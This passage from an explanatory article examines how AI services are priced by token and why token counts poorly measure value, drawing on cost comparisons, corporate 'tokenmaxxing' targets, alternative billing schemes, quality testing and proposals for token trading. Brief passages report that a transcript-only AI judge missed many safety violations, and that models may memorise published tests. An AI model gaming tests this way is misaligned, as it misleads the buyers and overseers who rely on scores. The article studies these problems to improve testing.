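| GPT 5.4 | 183,000 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 89,000 | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 227,000 | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82,000 | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
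| DeepSeek V3.2 | 237,000 | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |

DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much per attempt. On average, an Opus token cost about 19 times as much as a DeepSeek token.

The reversal in the invented example also happened here. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 19% less than Opus per attempt but 3% more per reliably completed task. The effect was small, though, and the three cheapest models per attempt were also the three cheapest per completed task. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the method is now more useful than the prices.

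Extra tokens also helped some models much more than others. When Ye and colleagues let GPT 5.4 reason for longer, its output rose from about 2,400 to 5,500 tokens per attempt, but the share of tasks it passed three times rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output rose from about 1,700 to 4,300 tokens, and its share rose from 32.3% to 55.9%.

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared a small model with a large one on 40 tasks. In the clearest comparison, the large model's success rate was 26.7 percentage points higher. Judged by token count alone, it would have seemed to cost the same as the small model, at 0.6 to 0.7 cents per task. It actually cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents because each of its tokens was more expensive.

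A high token count can also accompany failure. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), OpenAI's old GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens per run as Anthropic's Claude, cost 2.25 times as much and failed in 39% of its 18 runs. Claude completed all of its runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that, across 500 coding problems, agents were less accurate on those that took more input tokens. Harder problems probably cause both the high use and the failures, so using fewer tokens wouldn't necessarily improve the answers.

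Liu Xingliang, a scholar of the digital economy, told Beijing Business Today in November that companies should look at the cost of completing one acceptable task, the time it saves and the income it creates.

### When token use becomes a target

Some companies have treated high token use as an achievement in itself. The Straits Times' *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", the idea that employees should use as many tokens as possible.

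*大家都在用AI，但没人算清Token这笔“账”* (Chen Zhuoyu and Sheng Rui, 2026) quotes a programmer in China who works at a large trading website and uses 2 billion tokens a day. The programmer said the department ranks employees by token use, and managers call in anyone who uses too little in a month. Some administrative staff leave software running without producing anything, just to raise their count.

This is one unnamed employee's account, and the other Chinese evidence is also weak. A September opinion column on the news site ifeng claims that some Tencent development teams make engineers use a set number of tokens a day to qualify for a good performance rating. It also says an Alibaba division replaced daily active users with token consumption as its main measure of success. The column relies partly on unnamed sources, so it doesn't show how common such targets are.

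The same column reports that Meta employees built a ranking of the 250 heaviest users, with the top user consuming about 281 billion tokens in 30 days. It also says Amazon closed its own internal AI ranking after employees made unnecessary calls to improve their scores and computing costs soared.

Managers choose token counts because they are easy to collect. It is much harder to tell whether a feature was ready early because of AI or because it was simple. But a token target can reward a team for choosing a model that costs more for the same work. A team using model A from the example would use 10 million tokens and spend 20 yuan to finish 100 tasks. A team using model B would use about 2.2 million tokens and spend 13 yuan, but it would come last in a ranking by token use.

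Better metering wouldn't solve this, because an accurate meter also counts tokens from software that runs for no purpose. Governments could make the same mistake. Sheng Shihao wants Zhejiang to use token throughput as a core indicator of its AI economy, although he writes that "effective tokens" have no authoritative definition. If officials' careers depended on that indicator, they would have a reason to encourage waste.

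Chen and Sheng report that in June Tencent began adjusting token allowances by job and department to control costs and reduce waste. Wang Xiaoyi, a professor of marketing at Zhejiang University, told them that companies should give more tokens to people whose work creates more value and shouldn't force everyone to use AI.

### Why a billing unit need not measure value

A unit can be useful for billing even if it doesn't measure value. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) argues this from the history of electricity. Early suppliers charged a monthly fee per lamp because they could count lamps without instruments. Around 1889, a new kind of meter let them charge for the energy they delivered, though it didn't record how bright the light was or whether anyone was in the room.

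Sarantinos argues that metering should never include a judgement of quality, because the seller could dispute that judgement. A taxi meter, for example, measures distance and not the driver's skill.

This is a good defence of the token as a settlement unit. Buyer and seller only have to agree on the number, and they can do so for visible text from a named model with a published tokenizer. But this defence doesn't justify adding up tokens from different models as a measure of economic output. A national total shows how much text the models processed, but it would also rise if every model became wordier.

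Electricity also needs less quality control than AI. Sarantinos accepts that one piece of AI output may contain an insight and another of the same size may be confident nonsense, so the proposal combines a simple meter with a separate institution that grades models and sellers. Sarantinos's company, Veltisto, has a commercial interest in such a market, but readers can judge the argument without relying on the company's data.

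### Other ways to charge

The NDA is studying payment by result, which comes closest to charging for value. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing by an employee of a billing platform, gives the example of Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Intercom charges $0.99 for each query Fin resolves and bills for at least 50 a month ($49.50).

The seller then pays for failed attempts. In the example with models A and B, it would choose B to save money, and the customer wouldn't have to compare token prices.

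Deciding what counts as a result is difficult. If a customer gives up and closes the chat, the seller may record the query as resolved. The survey also puts Salesforce's Agentforce in this category because it charges by the conversation, but a conversation can end without a solution. For a legal memo or a business plan, it may take months to find out whether the advice was good.

Sellers would also charge extra for the risk that a task needs many tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the coding problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. A seller that charged the same price for both could lose money on token-heavy problems, so it would have to raise the price or turn such work away.

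Charging by computing time reflects the seller's costs more closely than charging by token, and it works well for a customer who rents a whole machine. But *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) explains that one chip can serve many customers at once, and researchers are still comparing ways to divide the cost between them. A customer on a shared chip couldn't check that division. Charging by time can also reward inefficiency. If a task takes 10 seconds on a new chip and 30 on an old one, the seller earns three times as much by using the old chip at the same hourly rate.

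Flat subscriptions are easy to understand, but they work best when customers have similar needs. ByteDance's Doubao launched professional plans in June for 68 to 500 yuan a month. In May, a programmer in Hangzhou whom Chen and Sheng call Zhao Zhe used 9.16 billion tokens at work, which he valued at about 60,000 yuan, or about 120 times the price of the most expensive Doubao plan. No seller could offer him unlimited use at that price, so flat plans tend to have allowances, and the seller still has to measure usage. Light users may pay for more than they need. A designer in the same article buys single-day memberships second-hand because he would waste part of a monthly one.

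Sarantinos proposes compressing the output with a standard program, zstd, and charging for each kilobyte of the result. Like charging by the character, this lets customers check the amount of visible text themselves. Compression also shrinks repetition, so a seller would earn almost nothing by repeating the same sentence. Input and reasoning would be free, so the seller would gain nothing by inflating them.

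The main weakness appears when the input is long and the answer is short. Suppose a customer sends a contract of 100,000 tokens and asks for a yes or no. At 2 yuan per million input tokens, the seller would normally charge 0.20 yuan for reading it. The compressed answer might be 20 bytes, which would bring in 0.0004 yuan at an invented price of 0.02 yuan per kilobyte. Sarantinos expects sellers to cover such losses by raising the output price for everyone, so customers with short questions would subsidise those with long documents.

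Token billing remains a reasonable choice for software developers, who can measure their own success rates and switch models. A small business that wants its customers' questions answered would find payment by result easier to judge, if the contract clearly defines a result.

### What quality testing could add

A quality test could measure the success rate, which a token bill doesn't show. Model A's seller would then have to publish two figures, 2 yuan per million tokens and 0.20 yuan per finished test task. Customers could see that model B was cheaper for that kind of work.

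The test would have to measure the success rate, tokens used and price, as well as the speed and reliability in CAICT's baseline. Testers need the first three from the same runs to calculate the cost of a finished task. They would also have to fix how long the model may reason, since this setting alone changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's result by 23.6 percentage points. They should test the service as customers receive it, because a seller may run a weaker version of the model.

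One overall grade would hide important differences. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second in professional conversations but seventh in general tasks. A hospital, a software company and a call centre would each need a grade for their own kind of work.

Testers also have to check both what an agent wrote and what it did. Ye and colleagues' system examined activity logs and the final state of the files. An AI judge given only the transcript missed 37 of the 96 safety violations that the full system found. On ordinary quality questions, the system's AI judges gave the same score as human reviewers about 95% of the time, so they can do some of the checking.

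Developers may also train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident. Sarantinos suggests generating new tasks for every test and comparing a model's scores on them with its scores on familiar tasks of equal difficulty. A model that solves 85% of the familiar tasks and 82% of the new ones probably has the skill, while one that solves 90% and 40% has probably memorised the answers.

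Testing would have to continue after a model goes on sale, because sellers can change the model at any time. Sarantinos proposes hiding questions with known answers among real requests, starting at 0.05% of traffic, or 500 a day for a service that receives a million daily requests. The proposal would also bar sellers from paying for their own grades.

Finer grades require more testing. By a standard statistical calculation, about 20 tasks per model are usually enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from 50%, but distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 700. A Chinese standard could therefore start with a few broad grades for common kinds of work and add legal memos and business advice later.

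### Trading tokens

The NDA's June plan mentions token trading, but no official document describes a contract or an exchange for it. Wang and Xu write that customers still buy tokens mainly through a few platforms' closed systems. Wang and Xu want common contracts and settlement rules, and certificates that give the holder a right to tokens.

A contract for tokens would be difficult to write because it would have to specify the model or a quality grade, the tokenizer, the mix of input and output, the speed and the delivery date. If it promised a billion tokens without naming a model, the seller would deliver the cheapest ones. At the average costs in Ye and colleagues' test, a billion DeepSeek V3.2 tokens would cost about $300 and a billion Claude Opus 4.6 tokens about $5,500. *Token-as-a-Utility* notes an earlier proposal for a "standard inference token" for futures, which are contracts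 to buy something later at a price fixed now. The proposal had no working method for measuring that token.

Exchanges are starting with computing power rather than tokens. An hour on a named chip is easier to define than a token of a given quality. A Shanghai policy document calls for preparatory work on computing-power futures, Yicai reported in June. In the United States, the electricity derivatives exchange Nodal also plans AI computing-power futures, in competition with the exchanges CME and ICE, according to Eastmoney's *美国电力衍生品交易所Nodal Exchange计划推出AI算力期货* (2026).

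Banks have moved faster than exchanges. Economic Daily reported in October that six banks had offered AI companies nearly 2 billion yuan of credit under a "token loan" scheme in Beijing's E-Town. A bank can lend to a company that sells tokens without assuming that they are interchangeable with another company's.
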